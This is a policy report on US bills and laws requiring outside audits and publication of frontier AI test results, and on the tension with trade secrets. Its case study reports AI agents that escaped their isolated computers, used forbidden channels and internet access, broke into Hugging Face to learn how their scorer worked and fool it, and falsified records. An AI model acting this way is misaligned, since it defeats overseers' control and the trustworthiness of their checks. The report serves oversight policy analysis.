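# Independent review and public reporting of AI test results: what legislators propose, and the conflict with trade secrets

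## AI testing today and the laws that would open it to outsiders

The few companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence models also run most of the tests that show what those models can do and how dangerous they are. Each company decides how much of its results to publish. Since 2023, legislators in the United States have drafted bills to change this. Some would make developers have outside experts review their work, some would make them publish more, and a few would do both. California, New York and Illinois now have laws on the subject, but only the Illinois law requires developers to hire an outside auditor, starting in 2028.

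Test results may contain trade secrets, meaning information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A developer that must publish a report therefore usually has the right to redact passages first. How much the public can read depends heavily on how each law defines its terms.

### Models, tests and the documents about them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time, and the developer is the company that trains it. Because "most capable" is a poor legal test, most American bills instead count the arithmetic operations used in training and set the threshold at 10^26. A good AI chip performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, so one chip would need more than 3,000 years to reach the threshold, and 20,000 chips running at full speed would need about two months. The idea of a compute threshold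 comes from an executive order by President Biden, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state, foreign and industry rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Compute is only a proxy for capability, because a better training method can produce an equally capable model with less of it.

An evaluation tests what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. A tester might give the model software with a hidden flaw to see whether it can find and exploit it, or pose as a customer who wants a nerve agent and try to talk the model out of refusing. Results like these can influence governments. In April 2026, the developer Anthropic restricted the release of its model Mythos, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. According to CSIS, the White House then briefly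 considered reviewing the most capable systems before their release.

Developers write two kinds of documents related to their evaluations. A safety framework, which the bills call a frontier AI framework, is a standing set of rules for assessing and reducing severe risks. It defines which abilities would count as dangerous and what the company will do if a model has them. A transparency report, often called a system card, comes out with a particular model and describes that model's risk assessments and their results. For example, a framework might require certain safeguards before a model capable of designing a pathogen goes on sale, and a reader would check the transparency report to find out whether the new model has that ability.

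### Who does the testing

Developers do most AI testing with their own staff, on models that nobody outside the company has used yet. They also invite or hire outside evaluators, such as the research organisations METR and Apollo Research, which work with whatever access the developer agrees to give them.

Government institutes also test models. The United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, and Britain has the AI Security Institute. CSIS reports that by June 2026 CAISI had agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, in addition to older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. An executive order of June 2, 2026 told federal agencies to build a wider voluntary scheme, in which a developer may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.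 MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the order expressly bars reading it as authority for compulsory licensing or preclearance.

All of this testing is voluntary, so a developer that dislikes an evaluator's terms can decline them. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wants to make the government's own testing mandatory, and argues that private testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace it. The American AI Security Act, which he introduced on November 10 with the Republican Mike Lawler, would give the National Security Agency (NSA) 30 days, extendable by another 30, to examine a model before release. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deploying the model, though according to MeriTalk it could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

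### What counts as a catastrophe

The American bills cover catastrophic risk and leave out most of the harms that people associate with AI. How a bill defines catastrophic risk determines what the frameworks, reports and reviews must address. The most detailed recent definition is in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill whose full name is the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act.

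Under that bill a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a very large harm in a single incident. The harm must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. It must also come about in one of these ways:

- The model gives help, not publicly available, in developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
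- The model, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The bill's definition excludes risks from information that people could already get from a source "other than a foundation model". Suppose a model explains how to make a poison that kills 60 people. The risk falls outside the definition if anyone could have found much the same explanation in a library, but not if the only other source was a rival company's chatbot. The bill's meaning of property also leaves out the loss of value of equity, so if a model set off a panic that wiped $500 billion off share prices, that loss would not count.

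A harder case is an unsupervised AI agent that steals $3,000 from each of 400,000 people, for a total of $1.2 billion. That exceeds the threshold only if the thefts together count as a "single incident", a term the FRONTIER Act does not define. A developer deciding whether to assess its models for mass fraud would have to guess how the thefts would be counted.

State versions differ mostly in detail. CSIS found that all the current state bills it compared set the threshold for harm at 50 to 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the European Union also counts disrupted infrastructure, violations of rights and environmental harm. In the United States, a model that discriminated against a million job applicants would fall under other laws.

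### From a licensing proposal to an audit law

In 2023 OpenAI called for government licences for powerful models. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a short framework for legislation centred on an independent oversight body that would license and audit developers, but the proposal never went beyond a framework.

California followed with SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have required a yearly outside audit and the ability to shut a model down completely. It would also have put duties on companies that rent out computing power. Industry fought it hard, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He instead commissioned an expert report, which came out in June 2025. Its proposals included having independent experts test models.

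Legislators then repeatedly added audit requirements to bills and removed them. Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, initially did not require developers to hire a third-party auditor. Legislators added that requirement in July 2025 but removed it before sending the bill to Newsom, who signed it that September. The first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act contained a similar requirement, but it met what CSIS calls fierce opposition and was absent from the text that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. Both statutes require a developer only to disclose whether it used an outside reviewer. In the same period, Michigan's H.B. 4668 and Illinois's H.B. 3506 proposed mandatory audits, while Massachusetts's S. 2630 proposed disclosure instead.

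On July 6, 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, which requires a third-party audit of whether a developer complies with the law's section on safety frameworks. The law firm DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require third-party audits of AI models. That slightly overstates its scope, because the auditor doesn't have to test the models or judge whether the framework is any good. California and New York had both dropped an audit requirement a year earlier. CSIS concluded that the heaviest state proposals fail and the modest ones pass, and compliance audits now seem to belong to the second group.

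Other states have considered who would carry out the reviews. Virginia's SB 384, now law, requires officials to study whether a system of independent verification organizations (IVOs) would work. These are outside bodies that a government licenses or recognises to assess developers. In California, SB 813 as introduced in 2025 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify models, and AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors.

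The main American instruments compare as follows. The entry for the FRONTIER Act describes the text of July 2026.

| Instrument | Status | Who it covers | Outside review | What developers publish | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed, September 2024 | Developers, compute providers, auditors | Yearly audit | Redacted audit report | Never took effect |
| California SB 53 | In force | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | Optional; developer discloses whether it used any | Safety framework, transparency reports | January 1, 2026 |
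| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025 | Large frontier developers | Optional; developer discloses whether it used any | Safety framework, transparency reports | January 1, 2027 |
| Massachusetts S. 2630 | Bill; at an early stage in June 2026 | Frontier developers | Optional; developer discloses whether it used any | Safety framework | Not enacted |
| Michigan H.B. 4668 | Bill; not close to approval in June 2026 | Frontier developers | Required | Safety framework | Not enacted |
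| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 6, 2026 | Large frontier developers | Yearly compliance audit | Safety framework, transparency reports, audit summary, redacted audit report | January 1, 2027; audits from January 1, 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Bill; sponsor rewriting it in November 2026 | Frontier developers in three tiers | Yearly compliance audit for large developers; IVO assessment as well for very large ones | Safety framework, transparency reports, audit summary, redacted audit report | Audits one year after enactment; IVO assessments one year after the first suitable licence |
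| American AI Security Act | Bill; introduced November 10, 2026 | Developers of covered foundation models | NSA review before release | No duty reported | Not enacted |

### The federal bill

The FRONTIER Act began as part of a larger draft bill. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have frozen state AI laws for three years, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported. On July 23 they introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, H.R. 9925. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party, and shows that the bill was referred to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce.

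One of the six, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, pressed in August for a committee vote in September. After OpenAI's AI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July, he also wanted to add language on keeping models contained, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

Then the November elections gave Democrats both chambers. On November 19 Trahan released an outline of a revised bill that would let stricter state laws stand, but ten days later the full text was still not out, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), citing Politico, report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes and that Trahan may proceed without him. The revision would also add disclosure and audit duties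 for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. H.R. 9925 will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first, and any successor would then have to be introduced as a new bill. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects the new majorities to press for legislation on frontier models but calls its scope and timing uncertain, with a Republican still in the White House.

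### Which companies the July text would reach

According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill sorts developers into tiers, and each tier carries the duties of the ones below it. Any company that has trained a frontier model, or started to, is a frontier developer and must publish transparency reports and report serious incidents. A large frontier developer must also publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly compliance audit. A very large one must also hire an IVO, which judges whether the company's precautions are adequate.

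The FRONTIER Act classifies developers by both their revenue and their spending on AI development over the preceding 36 months. A large developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a very large developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. The totals include affiliates, and a company's size is determined on the first day of each month.

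Suppose the bill has become law and IVOs have been working for some time. Halden, a hypothetical company founded in January 2027, trains a model with 0.8 × 10^26 operations, then uses another 0.3 × 10^26 on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training by trial and reward. Neither run alone crosses the threshold for a frontier developer, but Halden qualifies as one because the bill counts the total, 1.1 × 10^26.

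Its revenue is $10 million in 2027, $60 million in 2028, $900 million in 2029, $3 billion in 2030 and $6 billion in 2031. Its AI spending in those years is $0.2 billion, $0.7 billion, $2.5 billion, $7 billion and $9 billion. If the money flows evenly within each year, the monthly check gives:

| Date | Revenue, past 36 months | AI spending, past 36 months | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1, 2029 | $70 million | $0.9 billion | Frontier developer only |
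| February 1, 2029 | $145 million | $1.1 billion | Large |
| January 1, 2031 | $4.0 billion | $10.2 billion | Large |
| April 1, 2031 | $5.4 billion | $12.3 billion | Very large |

Halden has 90 days to comply each time it moves into a higher size category. It must publish its framework and retain an auditor by May 2, 2029, and must retain an IVO by June 30, 2031. For most of the first quarter of 2031, it has spent enough to count as very large but has not met the revenue test. California's SB 53 has no spending test and counts a developer as large if its revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Halden would therefore not be large under SB 53 until January 2030, eleven months after it became large under the federal bill.

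Under the revenue test, a company with no revenue of its own or from affiliates would not count as a large developer, however capable its models were. It could raise $12 billion from investors and spend all of it on training, and still not need a safety framework or an audit. If it kept its models for internal use, it would not have to publish a transparency report either, because that duty arises only on deployment, which excludes internal use. It would still have to report critical safety incidents, such as the theft of a model or a loss of control over it.

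The bill would also let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation. The Under Secretary would have to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which allow a smaller training run to produce an equally dangerous model, but only Congress could lower the thresholds in response. The European Union's compute threshold is already lower, and CSIS notes that EU rules also let regulators designate a smaller model if it poses a systemic risk.

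## Why developers' own test reports may not be enough

Illinois will require outside audits from 2028, and the FRONTIER Act would require them nationally. The case for such laws rests on four premises:

1. Developers know things about their models that outsiders cannot learn from the released product.
2. Developers have reasons to test lightly or to report selectively.
3. Outside reviewers would find things that developers miss or leave out.
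4. Someone who reads the findings can act on them.

The argument for independent review depends on all four conditions. If outsiders could learn everything by using the product, they could test it themselves without a law giving them access. A review would also cost money without changing anything if nobody could act on its findings.

Much of the recent evidence comes from an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Some of its AI agents, which are models that use software tools to work through a task on their own, escaped the isolated computers they ran on and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI and an outside team published separate reports on August 26, so readers can compare the developer's account of its own failure with that of outsiders who saw some of the same records.

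### What outsiders cannot see

Anyone with an account can test a released model, and researchers often find faults that way, but they can't observe the testing done before release. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), public information rarely reveals the exact conditions of a test, whether its conclusions hold outside the test, or whether the developer softened or withheld bad results. The paper argues for outside audits, and its many co-authors include staff of the evaluators METR and Apollo Research.

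Test results can depend heavily on the conditions of the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a model's tendency to break into surrounding systems during a hacking test could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI added the instructions and software used with models in ChatGPT. To use invented numbers, a model might attempt a break-in in 100 of every 500 runs without these additions and in 1 of every 500 with them. A developer could truthfully publish either figure, and readers could not work out the other from it.

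Outsiders can test the released products that people use, but those tests can miss dangers in a company's internal models. The harm in July came from a model that nobody outside OpenAI could use, so nobody could have discovered the danger by testing ChatGPT. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

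The public learned of the break-in quickly only because it had a victim, Hugging Face, which disclosed the intrusion on July 16, four days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents. An earlier episode had no victim to disclose it. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages through an unauthorised channel, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. Outsiders first heard about this in August, when OpenAI staff described it at a security conference.

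### Reasons to test lightly

A developer that finds a dangerous ability in a new model may have to delay the release, pay for safeguards or explain the finding to customers, while its rivals carry on. It avoids all of this if it doesn't find the ability, which can happen without anyone lying. OpenAI acknowledges that agents with very large reasoning budgets drove most of the July incident, so a tester who used less computing time would probably have seen better behaviour and could have reported it in good faith.

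Safety frameworks are supposed to limit this freedom by committing a company in advance. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined how firmly they do so. In December 2025 they scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 scores, they gave the passages they based it on and their reasoning.

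Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated that a company that adopted the best practice found anywhere among the twelve would score 54%.

| Area | Median score | Score with the best practice of any company |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks (safeguards and monitoring) | 21% | 54% |
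| Governance (who decides, who checks, what is disclosed) | 20% | 75% |

The gap is widest in governance, where companies could adopt one another's practices without any new science. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and most used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions like pausing development. The Illinois law requires an auditor to judge whether a company followed its own framework, which is hard to do when the framework says only that the company may consider an action. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without clearly justifying the change.

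These scores measure what companies promise on paper. A company might test far more thoroughly than its framework requires, or do much less than it promises. The benchmark is also demanding, because aviation and nuclear power had decades to develop their practices. The study therefore shows that developers' frameworks allow light testing, but not that any developer has tested lightly.

#### Reputation and liability

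Developers already have reasons to be careful. A company that hides a danger may lose customers and staff when the truth comes out, and its victims can sue. OpenAI's conduct after the incident lends this objection some support. It published a 37-page report, from which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. For example, staff traced a June 27 alert to a hacking test whose agents were using an internal service as a message board. OpenAI disclosed that the on-call team advised there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI also paused some training, at what it called significant cost.

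But a developer's reputation suffers only from what people can find out. By the time OpenAI wrote its report, Hugging Face had already disclosed the break-in publicly, so staying silent would have looked worse than being open about it. The objection is weakest when outsiders know least, such as when a developer discovers a dangerous ability in an unreleased model. With no victim and no leak, the developer faces much less pressure to disclose it.

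Liability is also a weaker deterrent when the possible damage exceeds what a company can pay. Suppose that Halden, the hypothetical developer from the previous section, is worth $20 billion and trains a model that could cause $100 billion in damage. Bankruptcy caps its loss at $20 billion, so the threat of lawsuits gives it reason to care about only a fifth of the harm. Lawsuits might also discourage testing, because a plaintiff could use a written result as evidence that the company knew of a danger. Courts could counter that by treating a failure to test as negligence, but a company can't know in advance how much testing a court would expect.

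#### More voluntary disclosure

Another objection is that developers are already solving the problem voluntarily. Twelve companies published safety frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul, though no American law required them to. In September 2026, Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, an outside reviewer that works inside a developer with continuing access to its staff and systems. That month, OpenAI and Anthropic both said that outside assessors should have editorial independence.

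A company can withdraw or narrow anything it offers voluntarily. In October, Reuters reported, citing two unnamed sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI had as recently as October 5 been seeking strict control over what evaluators publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

Disclosure is also uneven across the industry. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers on how much they disclose about their models and business practices. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, when IBM scored 95 and xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The researchers had revised their questions and changed the group of companies, so the fall does not prove that any particular company became more secretive, but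 it is hard to argue from these scores that voluntary disclosure is steadily improving. The range of scores is more informative, because IBM's score shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business, though IBM has less to lose from disclosure than a company selling the most capable models.

### What the outside team found at OpenAI

The outside investigation is the best available test of whether reviewers find things that developers don't report. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to study how its agents had behaved. They spent six days on site over three visits and took no fee, though they used about $400,000 of free computing credits.

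OpenAI acknowledges that it had not applied the safeguards from its public products to these tests, and that the software it used elsewhere to monitor models' written reasoning was not running on them. According to OpenAI, its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents on the unauthorised message board and about 700 that took part in the attack. Their most important finding was that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring software worked, so that they could fool it into accepting answers they already knew how to produce. News reports had described the break-in as an attempt to steal the answers to the test.

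OpenAI's account partly agrees. It calls looking up solutions online a primary driver of the incident, but also describes agents that kept attacking Hugging Face after they had the right answer because they expected the scorer to reject it. OpenAI says the outside assessment informed its own analysis, so a reader can't tell how much of this OpenAI would have worked out alone.

The agents' motive affects what a developer should do next. If agents want the answers, the developer can hide them better, but if the agents want to deceive whoever checks their work, the developer also has to protect the records the checker relies on. The investigators found that agents had researched ways to falsify those records, and that about 7% of the transcripts they examined contained small successful falsifications. They also searched for agents that tried to warn a human and found none, though between three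 and six briefly considered it.

The outside report also included information missing from OpenAI's. The journalist Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that OpenAI had not published the instructions it gave the agents. Wijk and colleagues don't reproduce them in full either, but they report that OpenAI told each agent to use one specific software flaw and warned that it would fail if it used any other method. This rules out the explanation that nobody had told the agents about the limits.

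#### Reviewers who know less than the developer

Critics of mandatory review can point out that OpenAI's staff built the models, hold all the records and understand the systems far better than three visitors could after six days. The investigation supports this. On their first visit, the researchers started with about 80 transcripts, and OpenAI added about 200 at their request. The researchers then took a random sample of messages from the agents' message board and found 15 that concerned the attack, but they could trace only three of these to an agent in their transcripts. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and concluded that the researchers had about 30% of the relevant activity.

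OpenAI then invited the researchers back and gave them about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. The final collection covered slightly over 90% of the activity on the board. The researchers learned only on this third visit that agents had succeeded in falsifying records. If they had published after the second visit, they would have missed one of their main findings.

Even then they could not question the main research model, because OpenAI had locked it away. There was too much text for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the attacking agents, and the researchers wrote that they could not rule out that it had misled them.

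Reviewers do know less than the developer, but in this case they noticed that their data was incomplete, measured the gap and told OpenAI, which then collected a fuller set. Reviewers can check a developer's account without understanding the model better than the developer does, as long as they have enough access and no stake in the answer. Here OpenAI decided at every stage whether to grant that access. A law could take that decision away from the developer, though what access it should guarantee is a separate question.

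#### What OpenAI controlled before publication

OpenAI set the period under investigation, June 26 to July 13. This left out the agents' first use of message boards in May and most of their later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which went on until July 19. The parties agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI had asked for, about whether the design of the hacking test had contributed to the behaviour. They excluded several others:

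- whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern;
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances;
- how the behaviour had arisen in training;
- whether OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies were any good.

Those are the questions a regulator would most want answered. METR had proposed in July that independent inquiries also cover root causes, and The Decoder reports that METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months. A six-day visit could not have covered everything. Lack of time, rather than secrecy, therefore explains some of the narrow scope, but it doesn't explain why no one outside OpenAI was to judge its remedies later.

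OpenAI could also redact anything that was not already public, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. The private version quoted more than 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI, citing intellectual property, allowed 30 in the public version, and the researchers paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed figures on the length of the transcripts, details of the agents' budgets and some context on how it had trained and used the research model. The budget details would have been useful because OpenAI identified heavy reasoning as a main cause of the incident, and other developers might want to know how much reasoning was excessive.

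In response to OpenAI's comments, the researchers also made corrections and edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where the text says so. They also admit that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected their judgment calls in drafting and editing. They stand by their findings, but outsiders cannot compare the drafts to see how the changes in emphasis and tone affected the report.

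The case supports the claim that outsiders find more, but it is a single case with an unusually cooperative developer. The reviewers might have added much less information if OpenAI had stopped after the first visit, which it was free to do.

### Whether anyone acts on what is published

Customers could use review findings to choose between models, insurers to set premiums and legislators to write rules. One objection is that most of these people cannot interpret a technical report, and the few who can may have no power over the developer. Brundage and colleagues address the first problem by having an expert reviewer read the confidential material and publish a conclusion that others can rely on, much as a financial auditor does. An insurer would then not need to read 1,300 transcripts to learn whether the safeguards worked.

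Compulsory publication has a longer history in medicine. Drug companies pay for many trials of their own products, and for decades they could leave disappointing results unpublished. In 2007 Congress required the sponsors of most drug and device trials beyond the earliest stage to post summary results on the public website ClinicalTrials.gov, generally within a year of collecting the main data. The law allowed fines of $10,000 a day for violations.

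Many clinical trial sponsors ignored the duty to post their results. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre, researchers at Oxford, reported in *The Lancet* in 2020 that of 4,209 trials due to post results, 41% had done so on time and 64% had done so at all, which left about 1,500 with nothing posted. The government had not yet fined anyone. A duty to publish AI test results could fail in the same way if nobody enforces it, although a missing report would be much easier to notice than a missing trial result because there are only a handful of frontier developers.

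When companies did publish their test results, outsiders sometimes made good use of them. The drug company GlaxoSmithKline put its trial results in a public register after settling a lawsuit with New York State. In 2007 Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski of the Cleveland Clinic combined 42 trials of the company's diabetes drug rosiglitazone, many of them from that register, and found that patients taking it had 43% higher odds of a heart attack. The Food and Drug Administration strengthened the drug's warnings that year and restricted its use in 2010. It lifted most of the restrictions in 2013, after a new review of a large trial did not confirm the higher risk.

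The rosiglitazone case shows that publishing results lets outsiders raise an alarm, and that the alarm can turn out to be at least partly false. Nissen and Wolski had two advantages that a reader of AI reports would lack. The drug trials measured outcomes similar enough to combine, whereas developers test their models in different ways and often don't disclose the conditions. There was also a regulator that could restrict the drug, whereas no American agency has a comparable general power over a frontier model. Someone who found a serious danger in a published AI review could warn the public, stop buying the product or lobby for a law, but would have no regulator to ask for a recall.

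## What a reviewer is asked to judge

Readers can use an audit report only if they know which question the auditor answered. Legislators, lawyers and developers use the word "audit" for three different jobs:

- A compliance audit compares what a developer did with what its own safety framework promised.
- An adequacy assessment judges whether the framework and the safeguards make the risk low enough.
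- A direct test bypasses the paperwork. The reviewer runs evaluations on the model and reports how it behaved.

A developer can do well on one and badly on the others. Suppose the framework of Halden, the hypothetical developer from earlier sections, has two sentences on biological weapons. Under the first, Halden will test each new model before release to see whether it gives useful help with such weapons. Under the second, senior management will consider further safeguards if the model does so in more than half of the test conversations. Halden's staff then hold 200 conversations in which they simply ask the model for help, and it helps in 40, or 20%. Halden adds no safeguards and releases the model.

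The compliance auditor reads the test records, recounts the 40 conversations and passes Halden because it did everything it had promised. Halden would also have passed with a result of 60%, as long as its managers had held a meeting.

An adequacy assessor would fail a threshold set at a 50% success rate, because it does little to stop someone who wants a weapon and can ask more than once. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of working, ten attempts have an 89% chance of producing at least one success.

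Direct testers would also give it a failing result. They spend three weeks disguising their requests as vaccine research and splitting them into harmless-looking pieces, and they get useful help in 140 of 200 conversations, or 70%, which exceeds even Halden's own threshold. The compliance result still stands, because the framework never specified how hard Halden's staff had to try to get such help.

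A company can also fail a compliance audit even when its model couldn't hurt anyone, for example if its framework requires three executives to approve every release and only two sign.

Direct testing covers only the models that the testers receive, though it may look like the most reliable of the three. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor describes one part of a company correctly and then treats the result as true of the whole. The tested model may behave better than the company's other models, or the company may relax a filter a week after the test. The public product may also be secure while the servers that hold the model are not.

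### What a compliance auditor checks

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires the developers it covers to have a framework and hire an auditor each year, starting on January 1, 2028. The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe and explain any material deviations, and recommend ways to improve compliance. The report must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real power. An auditor could therefore report that a company's head of safety has no authority to delay a release, even if the company has followed every written procedure.

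The FRONTIER Act's section 4(c) would require an audit of large developers nearly identical to the Illinois one, but the federal auditor would check compliance with the developer's framework, while the Illinois auditor checks compliance with the whole section of the law that requires the framework. That section also requires transparency reports, limits redactions, and prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

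Suppose Halden had announced that its model posed no serious biological risk. Read literally, the Illinois law would require the auditor to consider whether the announcement was misleading, which is hard to do without looking at how the model behaves. The federal auditor would not be required to consider that question.

Lawyers describe the Illinois audit in different ways. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call it a yearly audit of the developer's compliance. The law firm Cooley writes that AI audits require companies to demonstrate that their safeguards work. Cooley's description goes further than the Illinois text, which requires a framework to describe the developer's approach to safeguards but doesn't set how effective they must be.

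Neither law requires the compliance auditor to test a model. Both require the framework to cover the use of third parties to assess risks and safeguards, but they leave the details largely to the developer. If Halden promised that an outside team would spend a month testing each model, the auditor could check whether it did, but there would be little to check if Halden promised only to use outside testers "where appropriate".

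### Whether compliance audits reward vague frameworks

Critics can object that compliance audits put companies at a disadvantage for making precise promises. Suppose Halden's rival Osier promises to run 500 test conversations, use two outside teams and stop any release if the model helps in more than 1% of cases. If one team drops out and Osier goes ahead with the other, its auditor reports a material deviation, while Halden gets a clean report for a much weaker process.

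Osier could also face a fine. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to comply with their own frameworks and set a penalty of up to $1 million for each day of a violation. Cooley adds that audit findings may become evidence in investigations and lawsuits. Osier's lawyers would therefore have good reason to suggest making next year's framework vaguer, like Halden's. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks are already vague about major decisions.

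The law can set minimum contents for a developer's framework. Illinois lists ten topics, including risk thresholds, cybersecurity and internal use of models, but a framework only has to describe "how the large frontier developer approaches" each one. Halden's threshold of one half would meet that requirement. The FRONTIER Act would go further and require the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to issue minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment and review them every year. Those requirements could specify how hard a developer must try to get dangerous help from its model.

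The federal compliance auditor would not have to check the framework against those rules, however. The government would do that or, for very large developers, the independent verification organization (IVO) that assesses adequacy. In Illinois, the auditor does have to check that the framework covers the required topics, but those topics are loosely defined.

A better reply is that frameworks are public. Under both texts, a developer that materially changes its framework must publish a justification within 30 days, so Osier could not copy Halden's framework without publicly justifying the change. Readers can also learn from a compliance audit whether a company follows its stated rules, which they can't learn from the framework alone. This is useful when the rules are strict, but when they are as weak as Halden's, a clean audit could mislead anyone who doesn't also read the framework, and I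 expect most customers won't.

### The adequacy assessment, day by day

Under section 5 of the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer's IVO would continually assess its framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards, including those for models the developer uses only internally. The IVO would decide how often to report, but would have to report at least once every six months.

Suppose Halden receives a report on December 1, 2031, that recommends a much lower threshold and a filter on biology questions. The IVO must send the report to the Under Secretary at the same time, so Halden can't keep the findings from the government while it prepares an answer. Halden has until December 15 to tell the IVO in writing what it has done or intends to do. The IVO then has seven days, ending no later than December 22, to give a signed opinion on whether those steps are adequate. By December 31, Halden must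 send the Under Secretary a post-assessment report containing its framework, a summary of the main findings and the IVO's opinion. It must also publish a summary and a redacted copy of the IVO's report by then.

Reviews can also happen between the regular reports. The Under Secretary can order an ad hoc assessment at any time to check earlier findings, see whether the developer has made the recommended changes, or follow up on a serious incident or major model change. The IVO must issue a supplemental report if it determines that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, its recommendations are no longer enough, or something the developer told the government is no longer accurate.

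| Step | Regular report | Supplemental report |
|---|---|---|
| IVO reports to the government and the developer | At least every six months | Within 7 days of its determination |
| Developer replies to the IVO | Within 14 days of receiving the report | Within 7 days of receiving the report |
| IVO gives its opinion on the reply | Within 7 days of receiving the reply | Within 7 days of receiving the reply |
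| Developer reports to the Under Secretary | Within 30 days of receiving the report | Within 21 days of receiving the report |

The events at OpenAI in summer 2026 help show whether these deadlines are short enough. Suppose the June 27 alert about the agents' message board had led an IVO to determine that day that its earlier approval no longer held. Its supplemental report would have been due by July 4, OpenAI's reply by July 11 and the IVO's opinion by July 18. The agents had broken into Hugging Face by July 13. The government would have had the report more than a week before that date, but only if the IVO had taken the alert more seriously than OpenAI's on-call team did.

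Emergencies follow a faster procedure. If an IVO determines that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary may then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. The 72 hours start when the IVO makes its determination, so it could spend three weeks confirming worrying behaviour without missing the deadline.

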